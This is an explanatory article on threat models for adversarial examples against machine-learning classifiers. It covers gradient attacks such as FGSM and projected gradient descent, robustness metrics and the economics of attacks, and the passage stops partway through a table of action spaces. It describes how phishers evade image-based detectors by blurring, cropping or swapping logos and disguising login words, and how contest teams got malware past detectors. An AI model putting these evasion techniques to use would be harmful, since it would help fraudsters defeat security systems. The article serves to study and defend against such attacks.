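# Threat models for adversarial examples: what attackers want, what limits them, and how to test a defence fairly

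## What is an adversarial example, and what game do defence papers usually play?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning system err. One example is a spam email whose sender has misspelled the words that a filter looks for. Another is a photograph of a panda in which someone has changed every pixel by an amount too small to see, so that an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) labels it a gibbon. Researchers have studied such inputs since 2004, at first in spam filtering. The field grew large after 2013, when a group working mainly at Google and New York University found that the best image classifiers then available failed on pictures that looked, to a person, just like ones they got right.

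Researchers soon proposed defences. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, counted more than 150 papers on the subject in the previous two years. Most defence papers test their ideas in the same abstract game, in which the attacker receives a random test input, may change it by up to a small fixed amount, and wins if the system makes a mistake.

### Two definitions

Under the broad definition, an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, whatever it looks like. A spammer who draws an image from scratch to slip past a filter has made an adversarial example. This definition goes back to OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017). Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) because it emphasises the attacker.

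Under the narrower definition, someone takes an input that the system handles correctly and changes it slightly, and the system errs on the result. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term for this case in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though they were not studying a security question. As Biggio and Roli tell it, they wanted to see what a network had learned to rely on, so they looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to alter, but the changes were almost invisible. In one demonstration, the image network AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich, and the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

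Random noise harms a classifier far less than a designed change does. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. When they used designed changes about one-sixteenth as large, the classifiers under attack got none right.

Security researchers had come to adversarial examples separately, through work on spam and malware. Biggio and Roli trace this work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could fool a simple filter and leave the message readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues did the same to detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). They too capped the distance between the altered file and the original, but their cap represented the attacker's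 effort, or the number of words a spammer can swap before the advertisement stops making sense. Within that cap, they saw no reason to keep the change small. An input that only just crosses the decision boundary stops working if the defender moves the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker aims for the most confident error the cap allows. According to Biggio and Roli, the main misconception about these attacks is that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed.

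The narrow definition became standard anyway, at least in machine learning, partly because the pictures were startling and partly because it solved a practical problem. If a change is small enough, a picture of a panda still shows a panda, so the right answer carries over from the original and a computer can score thousands of attacks without a person looking at any of them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as the result of a small, well-crafted change to a real input.

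### How a small change flips a decision

A linear classifier with three input features is enough to show how adversarial examples work. The classifier multiplies the features by the weights 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2 and adds the results to get a score. It labels a file "malicious" if the score is above zero and "harmless" otherwise. A malicious file with features (0.4, 0.6, 0.3) scores 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.08, so the classifier labels it correctly.

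The attacker may now change each feature by at most 0.1, a limit called epsilon. Moving every feature by the full 0.1 against the sign of its weight lowers the score most, so the first feature goes down, the second up and the third down. The features become (0.3, 0.7, 0.2) and the score becomes 0.15 − 0.21 + 0.04 = −0.02, which flips the decision. The score has fallen by 0.1, which is epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1). An attacker who chose the three directions by tossing a coin would flip the decision one time in eight.

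The effect looks small with three features, but Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that it grows with the number of features. If the weights have an average size of m and there are n features, the attacker can move the score by epsilon × m × n. The average weight in the example is a third. With 3,000 such features, about as many as a very small colour photograph has, the score could move by 100 instead of 0.1, with no single feature changing by more than 0.1. Extra features increase the effect of random noise far less, because most of the noise cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they moved each pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction. A shift of that size is visible, but people can still read the digits.

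Neural networks are not linear, so an attacker has to find the worst direction for each input. Two quantities from ordinary training make this easy. The loss, L(x, y), is a number that grows as the model's output for the input x gets further from the right label y. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each feature, which shows how fast the loss would rise if that feature rose. In training, engineers hold the inputs fixed and adjust the model to bring the loss down. An attacker holds the model fixed and adjusts the input to push the loss up. (For a linear classifier the gradient of the score is simply the list of weights, which is why the example needed no search.)

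Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every feature by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. An epsilon of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change the label on their picture of a panda to "gibbon". For a linear classifier with two labels, the method finds the worst-case change exactly. On a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one big step can miss the worst case. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued for projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and pulls the input back whenever it goes outside the limit.

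The limit on the size of a change is usually measured with an l_p norm, where p determines how size is measured. The l_∞ norm is the largest change to any one feature, the l_2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the l_0 norm is the number of features changed. In the example above, an epsilon of 0.1 flips the decision in the l_∞ norm but not in the l_2 norm, where the score can fall by only about 0.06 and the file stays "malicious". With an l_0 limit of one feature, the attacker can set the first feature to zero and bring the score down to −0.12. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes these three as the widely used measures and states that none of them perfectly captures what looks similar to a person.

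With more than two labels, the attacker's aim also needs stating. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the classifier must output one label of the attacker's choosing, so that the panda has to become a gibbon and a bear would count as a failure. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so targeted attacks should succeed less often. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" differently, for attacks aimed at particular users or inputs. The older security papers follow that habit.)

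### Why a robustness claim needs a threat model

Epsilon, the norm and the choice of aim are all parts of a threat model, which specifies the goal, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that a defence is claimed to resist. The goal is the error the attacker wants. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model's internals, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Capabilities are what the attacker may change and by how much. Biggio and colleagues had already described their PDF attack in these terms, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, made a precise threat model a requirement for any serious evaluation.

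A claim of robustness can't be tested without a threat model. Suppose someone claims only that an image classifier is robust. A critic can cause an error by pasting a large photograph of a dog over the cat in an image, or by tampering with the network's stored weights. If such attacks count, every classifier fails, and no experiment is needed to show it. If the defence's inventor can dismiss every successful attack as not the sort they meant, no experiment can count against the claim. Carlini and colleagues therefore argue that without a threat model, defence proposals are often either unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable.

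A defence paper might claim that an attacker who knows every weight, and may change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, can cause errors on no more than 40% of the test images. An attack within those limits that reaches 41% refutes the claim. An attack that needs 20 steps per pixel may be well worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim, and Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to distinguish between the two. The evidence needed to refute a claim also depends on its form. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that one more adversarial example cannot overturn an empirical score such as the 40% above, since the score already allows for failures. A certified defence, however, offers a proof that no change within epsilon alters the output for a given input, so one counterexample refutes it.

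Threat models also determine which results can be compared. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model. A success rate for triggers planted during training and one for adversarial patches measure different risks, even if the percentages match.

### Three reasons to study defences

The right threat model depends on why someone wants the defence. Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons, which lead to rather different experiments.

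The obvious motivation is security, where somebody gains from making the system fail and the defender wants to stop them. An evaluation should then measure how often a plausible attacker, with plausible access, gets what they want. For a malware detector, the only error of interest may be classifying a malicious program as harmless, since the opposite mistake doesn't help the attacker. The attacker's changes don't have to be small, because the modified malware must still work but needn't resemble the original.

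A second reason is reliability, which matters even when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. A deliberate search for failures does much better, and if a determined adversary can't make the system fail, chance probably won't either. Such a test should give the imaginary attacker full knowledge of the system, because the attacker is only a stand-in for chance, and the allowed changes should match the disturbances that the environment can produce. An average is a poor summary for this purpose, because a respectable average can hide a small group of inputs that are very easy to attack. Jung and Szyller gave 1% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a wrong label. They trained a defended classifier on the full set, then tested whether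 a small change to a mislabelled picture could bring back its original label. This worked for 91% of the pictures that the classifier had learned to mislabel, while an ordinary attack of the same size succeeded on 37% of ordinary pictures. They had picked the mislabelled pictures for being fragile, so the 91% figure doesn't estimate how normal inputs behave.

The remaining reason is scientific, and it is the only one of the three for which a barely visible change is interesting in itself. Classifiers match people on many recognition tasks, yet a perturbation can push a classifier's accuracy far below random guessing. Anyone who wants to study this gap has to measure changes that don't alter people's answers, so the experiment must include human judgements. It must also specify the conditions under which people view the images, because some adversarial images fool people under time pressure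 too.

### The standard rules

Defence papers have mostly settled on a single threat model whatever their motive. Under these standard rules the attacker receives a random test input x, with correct label y, and may add a change δ whose l_p norm is at most epsilon (ε). The attacker looks for the change that does the most damage:

δ_adv = the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Writing f for the classifier, the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that it still gets right after this:

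robust accuracy = the average, over test inputs, of 1 if f(x + δ_adv) = y and 0 otherwise

Gilmer and colleagues instead measure the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. They note that the literature often calls this quantity "adversarial robustness", which is confusing because the number rises as the model gets worse.

Papers also report attack success rates, which use a different denominator from robust accuracy. Jung and Szyller define the success rate over only the inputs that the classifier got right before the attack, and robust accuracy over the whole test set. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 360 of those. Clean accuracy (the share correct with no attack) is 90%, the attack success rate is 40%, and robust accuracy is 54%.

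The other common metric drops the fixed limit and asks how far the attacker has to go:

minimum distance = the average, over test inputs, of the smallest ‖δ‖ₚ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

In the linear example, the minimum distance is 0.08 in the l_∞ norm and about 0.13 in the l_2 norm, the points at which the score reaches zero. Robust accuracy at a given epsilon is the share of inputs whose minimum distance is larger than epsilon, so anyone who knows all the distances can draw the whole curve of accuracy against attack strength. Biggio and Roli recommend drawing that curve because a single epsilon can hide the difference between a model whose accuracy declines slowly and one whose accuracy drops sharply just past the limit.

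Mądry and colleagues turned the same rules into a training method, by choosing the model's parameters θ to make the attacker's best result as poor as possible:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ the maximum of L(x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the defence. In practice this means training on freshly made adversarial examples, which is known as adversarial training. It got their CIFAR-10 network to 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models on the same pictures at the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel and finds robust accuracies between 27% and 64%, with clean accuracies between 82% and 94%. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still consider this "toy" problem largely unsolved, though they look back with some envy on how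 clearly it is defined.

### What an attack can show

The formulas refer to the worst change within the limit. For the linear classifier, simple arithmetic finds it. For a deep network, the loss has many peaks, and a gradient search climbs the nearest one. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard in general, which means no known method does it efficiently in every case. So the robust accuracy reported in a paper is the share of inputs the model still classified correctly under a particular attack.

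This skews the result in one direction. Anyone can confirm an error that an attack finds by running the model on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no error exists, because the attack may have missed one. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. If an attack fools the model on 460 of 1,000 pictures, true robust accuracy on those 1,000 pictures is at most 54% and could be zero. Reported minimum distance is also an upper bound, since a better attack may find an adversarial example closer to the original picture.

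Clean accuracy doesn't have this problem. A test set can overestimate or underestimate it, and a larger test set reduces the error either way. More test images wouldn't reduce the bias in robust accuracy, which comes from a weak search for adversarial examples. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make this point formally in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* and show how large the bias can be. One defence that had scored 75% on a large image collection fell to 0% under a stronger attack, and many other defences also fell.

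Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that their search came close to the maximum. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures, and it kept reaching peaks of nearly the same height, though they conceded that a few isolated higher peaks might exist. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran every model on their public leaderboard through AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks, and invited outsiders to find stronger ones. Certified defences count only the inputs for which a proof of robustness exists, so their figure is a lower bound on robust accuracy. The true value lies between that bound and the accuracy measured under the best attack.

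### The charge of 2018

Gilmer and colleagues objected to the game itself, a more basic matter than the measurements. They reviewed the recent defence literature and tried to work out the rules each paper used, which they had to infer from the experiments when papers didn't state them, as many didn't. The rules were remarkably uniform: the attacker gets a random starting point, may change it by at most epsilon in some l_p norm, and aims to cause an error. Well over fifty papers used these rules and cited security as their motive, in phrases like "major security concern in real-world applications".

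This criticism excludes papers with other motives and the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, much of which started from actual attackers. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped to set up the l_∞ version of the game in 2014. According to the paper, he and his colleagues had meant it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones. Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, later defended the game on similar grounds. They granted that it is "highly limited", but thought a system that cannot withstand tiny changes will almost certainly not withstand an attacker with more freedom.

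That justifies the game as an exercise, but the papers in question also claimed that a better score makes deployed systems safer. To support that claim, they would have needed to name a system and an attacker who is bound by these rules. Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers into five groups by what they are free to submit, and found that the standard rules did not properly fit any group. They also knew of no applied work that had both used the rules to secure a real system and modelled the threats to it.

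## What do real attackers want, and how do they go about it?

People attack machine-learning systems for ordinary reasons, most obviously money. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes a fraud on a Chinese government tax office, which used face recognition to approve invoices. The thieves stole photographs of other people, animated them with deepfakes so the faces seemed to respond to the camera, and obtained $77 million under the stolen identities. Spammers on social networks earn far less per attempt. They post links to counterfeit goods, steal and sell logins, or run advance-fee scams, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022).

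Other attackers want access. A ransomware gang has to get its program past a malware detector before it can demand a ransom. Some users want to post material that a platform bans, such as nudity, hate speech or offers of guns, and some people want to harass or embarrass others. In 2016 Twitter users sent abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Tay soon began posting racist messages.

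For all of these people, a classification error is only one way to get what they want, and often an indirect one. Researchers have shown that small changes to a medical scan can turn a diagnosis of cancer into a benign one, or the reverse. Raff and colleagues point out that anyone able to insert such a change into a hospital's systems unnoticed could simply edit the patient's record.

An attacker can also succeed while the model gives the right answer. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on the step that shrinks a picture before classification. It makes the shrunken picture show something different from the original, so the system is fooled even though the model correctly labels the picture it receives. Other researchers made self-driving cars stop by projecting flat images of people in front of them. The cars' makers had tuned them to give priority to human outlines, so stopping was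 the intended behaviour.

### Benefit, cost and the decision to attack

An attacker who works for profit compares what an attack would bring in with what it would cost, including the cost of getting caught. Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to start from that comparison. The designer of a system first estimates how likely an attack is by weighing the attacker's benefit against the attacker's cost, so an attack with a high benefit and a low cost is very likely. The designer then combines that likelihood with the damage a successful attack would do to get the risk, and weighs the risk against the price of a countermeasure. It is worth having a cheap countermeasure against a high risk but not an expensive one against a low risk, and the cases in between call for judgement.

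Suppose a phisher puts up 100 fake bank pages (every number in this example is invented). Each page that gets past the detector earns $200 in stolen logins. If the phisher doesn't try to evade the detector, five pages get through. Blurring the bank's logo takes an hour, costs $30 and gets 30 pages through. A specialist who computes an optimised perturbation gets 60 through, but needs 80 hours at $100 an hour.

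| Method | Pages that get through | Income | Cost of evasion | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 5 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Blurred logo | 30 | $6,000 | $30 | $5,970 |
| Optimised perturbation | 60 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

The perturbation evades the detector twice as often as the blurred logo but earns the attacker a third less profit. Because the specialist's fee is a fixed cost, the perturbation becomes the more profitable option above about 133 pages, provided that it keeps working.

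Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, doubted that it would. In a Twitter exchange of July 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, he argued that the expensive part of such an attack is not the optimisation but engineering a tool that can produce many different attacks with no telltale pattern. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within a few hours if anyone used them at scale, and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool. The phisher in the example would then have to pay much of the $8,000 again.

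Battista Biggio, who worked on the early attacks on PDF detectors, replied that he and his colleagues had never tried to get past a complete antivirus product. They had wanted to show that some kinds of detector are much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two men had different attackers in mind. Berlin was talking about large-scale attacks, while many researchers imagine a subtle attacker. Someone with a single valuable target might not mind being blocked a few hours later.

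In the same invented example, each page that gets through costs its victims $400, so blurring adds $10,000 to the damage from a campaign and the perturbation adds $22,000. If the bank expects half of all campaigns to blur logos and one in a hundred to use a perturbation, the expected losses are $5,000 and $220 per campaign. A countermeasure that costs $1,000 per campaign is then worth buying against blurring but not against the perturbation, even though the perturbation adds more than twice as much damage when used.

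The company that could buy the countermeasure may not be the one that bears the loss. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine ransomware that gets past a commercial detector and locks a customer's files. If the customer pays the ransom, the detector's maker usually loses very little, because its contract or insurance protects it. If the customer refuses to pay, the maker may even earn money by helping to recover the files.

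Raff and colleagues apply the same kind of reasoning to one countermeasure in particular, a model that someone has trained to resist attack. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model errs no more often on attacks than on other inputs. If every error costs the same, the robust model is worth having only when

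z < A × p

If a standard model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to match it. This comparison leaves out training, which the paper estimates takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computation for a robust model. The paper advises most companies against training one.

The conclusion depends heavily on the formula's inputs. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic, since a bank may recover a loan it granted by mistake but not one that a fraudster has already laundered. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the formula allows the robust model to lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. Their other assumption favours robust models too much, because such models still err far more often on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. If a robust model got only 64%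 of attacked inputs right, the allowance would drop from 8.7 to about 6.5 points. The share of inputs that are attacks matters just as much, and a company can't look it up. Raff and colleagues suggest estimating an upper limit by having people check a random sample of the model's decisions.

### What a spammer has to get past

The phisher in the example had only one detector to beat. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe from the inside, since one of them worked at its parent company, Meta. Someone who wants to post a pornographic picture with a link in it has to get past all four:

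- The automation layer blocks bots and scripts. This also stops anyone who hopes to study the system by sending it a flood of queries.
- The access layer checks whether the person posting got their access legitimately, or is using a fake account, a hijacked one or a stolen access token.
- The activity layer compares the account's behaviour with that of normal users, including how fast it acts, what mix of things it does and how it interacts with other accounts.
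- The application layer examines the post itself for banned content such as nudity or hate speech.

Research papers usually attack the deep-learning models in the application layer. Facebook treats these models as the last line of defence and uses them mostly against small-scale violations by real users.

The economics of spam make spammers easier for the activity layer to catch. Hardly anyone who sees an advertisement for fake sunglasses buys a pair, so a spammer has to post far more than normal users do to earn anything. A spammer could post rarely and carefully imitate an ordinary user, but would then earn next to nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore expect such attackers to be rare, and think it acceptable for the activity layer to miss them.

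A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught them. The layers share information, so an account that the access layer flags as suspicious but doesn't block may get a lower posting rate limit. A separate step then chooses the response, which could be a ban, removal of the post, a CAPTCHA or no immediate action. The same post can get different responses at different times, for reasons outside the spammer's control. This is a serious obstacle to any attack that improves an input a little at a time, because the attacker has to know whether the last change helped. Facebook's description includes no figures for how often each layer fails.

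In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Microsoft Research, attacked machine-learning products with millions of users. They knew everything about how the products worked but seldom succeeded at the first attempt. Many of the weaknesses they found were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. The researchers concluded that unsophisticated attacks were more likely than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against.

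Their advice follows the principle of the work factor, which computer scientists had formulated by 1975. A defender can rarely make an attack impossible, but can try to make it take more effort than it is worth. One easy way is to stop answering anyone who submits several bad inputs in a row, because an attack probably takes many attempts.

### How phishers disguise their pages

To find out whether anyone uses adversarial examples outside research, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that in August 2022 held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then went through the logs of a security company that sells a detector for phishing pages.

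The detector uses several image classifiers, which identify logos, compare a page's appearance with that of other sites and find login forms. It scores how likely each page is to be phishing and sends pages with inconclusive scores to a human analyst. The study covered the 40 websites that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent 9,174 of them to analysts.

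Two of the authors checked these pages one at a time for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 or so had nothing in common with adversarial examples. They had confused the detector because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for instance when a company had a new logo.

The 100 candidates relied on tricks that need no machine learning. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and used cropping on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 and the logo on 13, and put in a different logo on 12. Less common tricks were stretching the logo (11), piling up several forms or images (10), adding patterns to the background (8), disguising login words, as in "Passwrd" (6), and masking part of the page (3). Some pages combined several tricks, so the counts add up to 147.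 Many of these tricks prevent software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't be certain how the phishers made these pages. They think it unlikely that an optimisation program produced the blurred logos, since someone who can blur a logo by hand has no reason to compute the blur.

A bigger problem is that the sample contains only pages with inconclusive scores, so analysts never saw pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless. A skilled attacker would try to make the detector confidently wrong, as Biggio and colleagues had argued about PDF files. The study therefore couldn't count the most successful attacks.

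### Queries are a poor measure of effort

Researchers often measure the resources an attack needs by counting queries, the inputs the attacker sends to the system before finding one that works. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 27% of the papers never mentioned the resources needed, and that the 57% that tried to measure them often left out human time and expertise. A contest held in 2021 shows how much difference this omission can make.

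The contest organisers gave each team ten phishing pages and access to seven detectors. Teams could change a page's code however they liked, as long as the page looked the same in a browser, and had to get each detector to report a probability of phishing below 0.1. Ties went to the team that had made the fewest queries. The contest ran for 42 days, and four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

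| Place | Queries | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people; first submission on day 31, last on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | First submission on day 31, last on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person; first submission on day 5, last on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Submissions from day 17 to day 42, probably automated |

The winners' attack used 47% fewer queries than the one in third place, but it probably took more working time. If two people worked on it for all 42 days, they spent 84 person-days, seven times the 12 days that the third-place entrant spent working alone (the paper says eight times). That is an upper limit, because nobody outside the winning team knows when it started work. The team, from the security company Kaspersky, said that it had waited to see how others did.

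The scoring rules also shaped the attacks. The winners said they had first thought of building a copy of the detectors and attacking that, which takes many queries but may need less human work. They dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had used, and instead changed the pages by hand, using their detailed knowledge of web code. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this story, since the winners submitted nine successful pages only seven hours after the second-placed team had finished. Still, the number of queries decided the contest and working hours didn't count, whereas a criminal facing a detector that allows unlimited queries would care more about the hours. On a site like Facebook, where too many queries get an attacker blocked, the criminal would again have to limit queries.

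In a 2020 contest, some entrants built malware detectors and others tried to get 50 malicious programs past them without breaking the programs. The best detector, which had a layer to catch attackers who probed it with queries, stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector. They did this mainly by embedding each malicious program inside another program, and they remarked that known, simple techniques had been enough.

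### Attacks outside the laboratory

The attackers in both contests were volunteers. Raff and colleagues looked for malicious attacks on working systems. They started from the case studies in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and dropped any that lacked a second detailed source or relied on human effort alone, such as the attack on Tay. They then added some well-known papers on attacks claimed to be practical, which gave them eight cases. For each case, they asked whether a real attacker would have had an easier route or gained anything, whether the defender could have stopped the attack without machine learning, and whether anyone but researchers had tried it.

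Three of the eight were academic demonstrations:

- A printed sticker on a hat stopped a face-recognition model from identifying the wearer. It worked much less well on other models, and a person who wears a strange sticker on their forehead attracts attention.
- A specially designed sound made a voice-recognition system accept the wrong speaker, but apparently only in a room of known size, with the speaker at a set distance from the microphone.
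- Researchers copied a commercial translation system by sending it sentences and training their own model on the answers. They did this for one pair of languages. Such products cover more than 100 languages, and copying every pair would take over 5,000 repetitions, so a thief might as well build a translation system from scratch.

Another three were weaknesses in real products, which outsiders reported to the companies. The antivirus program Cylance used a list of features typical of harmless software, and researchers found they could get malware past it by adding strings of text from this list. The email filter Proofpoint left traces of its scores in the messages it handled, so researchers could build a copy of its model and find emails that fooled both. Raff and colleagues rate this risk as low because Proofpoint's other defences still worked. The third company, which sold face recognition,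 had exposed its code and training data to anyone through a badly configured web service.

In the seventh case, Google presented evidence in 2011 that Microsoft's search engine Bing was copying its results. Microsoft denied it, and neither side would have needed machine learning. The remaining case, the tax fraud, is the only one of the eight in which criminals are known to have made money. They used deepfakes to impersonate real people, which counts as an adversarial example under the broad definition but has little to do with small perturbations. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints or in-person registration would have prevented most of the fraud.

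The review is unnecessarily harsh on some of these cases. Cylance's customers could install the program at home and take it apart, so criminals could have found the same weakness. Raff and colleagues accept this and say that a robust model was one of the few workable remedies. They also left out attacks by human effort alone, the kind that the phishing study found. Their result is therefore evidence that criminals rarely use algorithms to attack models, but it doesn't measure how often people get past models by hand.

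Other collections of incidents are small too. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) has a database of 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new ones. Many of them happened because an organisation had not followed established security practice. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) cites evidence of malware that got past detectors, failures in the vision systems of self-driving cars and manipulated search results, among other attacks.

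### What practitioners worry about

People who build machine-learning systems might know of attacks that never reach a public database. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 of them. Twenty-four (17.3%) said someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows, but most of their descriptions were vague or about something else, such as a data breach or criminals mining cryptocurrency on the company's computers.

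Only five people described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of these attacks involved training data. In one, data labellers who feared that automation would replace them stalled or sabotaged the work. The other three attacks involved evasion. One person reported that job applicants were spamming a recruitment system to improve their chances. Two reported that self-driving cars had misread images and planned dangerous paths, but doubted that anyone had caused this on purpose.

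The count of five may be too low. When asked about the privacy of training data, another question in the study, one participant described users who tried out comments to see which ones set off the company's spam and abuse filters, and then told other people how to get past them. This is rather well-organised evasion, but it is not among the five.

Participants also explained why evasion did or didn't matter to them. Those who dismissed it mostly said that an attacker couldn't get at the data (11 answers), that it was irrelevant to their product (10) or that nobody would have a motive (7). They were roughly doing the cost-driven analysis in their heads. Among the reasons for taking evasion seriously, 11 answers mentioned the harm to the model's performance, four said evasion was easy to carry out and four said it was hard to defend against. Before the questionnaire named any attacks, participants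 were asked about the most pressing security problems in AI. They mentioned evasion three times, poisoning of training data seven times, and ordinary security problems such as access control 35 times.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks deals with evasion, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data. They concluded that papers often assume more queries than a real attacker could make. They still considered evasion a practical threat, because some attacks need few queries.

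Practitioners could be calm because the risk is low or because they have never heard of it, and some evidence supports the second explanation. In one set of interviews cited by *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important, but 24% knew none of the common attacks on machine learning. People who haven't heard of evasion are unlikely to recognise it in their logs. Comissoneru, Swann and Xia (2020) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that most of the 28 organisations interviewed lacked the tools to protect their systems, or to detect and respond to attacks.

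People who know more about attacks on machine learning seem to worry more about them, as respondents did in the 2022 questionnaire. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. But their survey had only 12 participants, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference, and the p-values were close, at 0.035 for work experience in security and 0.056 for work experience in machine learning. These correlations also don't show whether people worry because they know more, or learned more because they were already worried.

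### How far this evidence reaches

Apart from the tax fraud, most documented attacks by real attackers are cheap and simple. But the evidence is incomplete, and some of the gaps would hide sophisticated attacks in particular. Apruzzese and colleagues say the only way to be sure whether attackers used gradients is to ask them, although forensic methods may eventually help. Published incident reports often leave out details about the company and its system, and Grosse and colleagues noted in 2024 that this makes it hard to work out what the attackers wanted.

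The evidence is also ageing. The contests took place in 2020 and 2021, the phishing pages date from July 2022, and the database of 32 incidents appeared in March 2024. None of these sources can establish how people attacked such systems in 2025 or 2026.

Even a complete record of past attacks would be a weak guide to future ones, because attackers change methods when another becomes easier. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking their models will eventually become the easiest way in. They think governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should prepare for this now, because their attackers have the most money or the most to gain.

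The attack itself can also get cheaper. Most of the expense in the phishing example was a specialist's time, so a tool that cut the work from 80 hours to eight would reduce the cost of the perturbation from $8,000 to $800. The profit would rise to $11,200, nearly twice what the phisher would make by blurring the logo.

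## What is the attacker free to change?

The phishers in the July 2022 logs could blur a logo, crop it or leave it out, because any page would work if victims mistook it for their bank's. In a threat model, the set of inputs that the attacker is allowed and able to submit is called the action space. To define it, Gilmer and colleagues ask who chooses the starting point (the unaltered input, if any, from which the attacker must begin) and what the attacker's changes must preserve.

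How hard an attacker is to stop depends partly on whether they can choose their starting point. A spammer who only wants to advertise pills is much harder to stop than someone who must get one particular letter past the filter, because the spammer can write a hundred different messages and rely on whichever gets through.

Gilmer and colleagues combine the answers into five action spaces, listed here roughly from the least freedom to the most:

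| Action space | Who chooses the starting point | What must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Chance | Everything a person could notice |
| Content-preserving change | Chance | The particular content, such as this film or this person's face |
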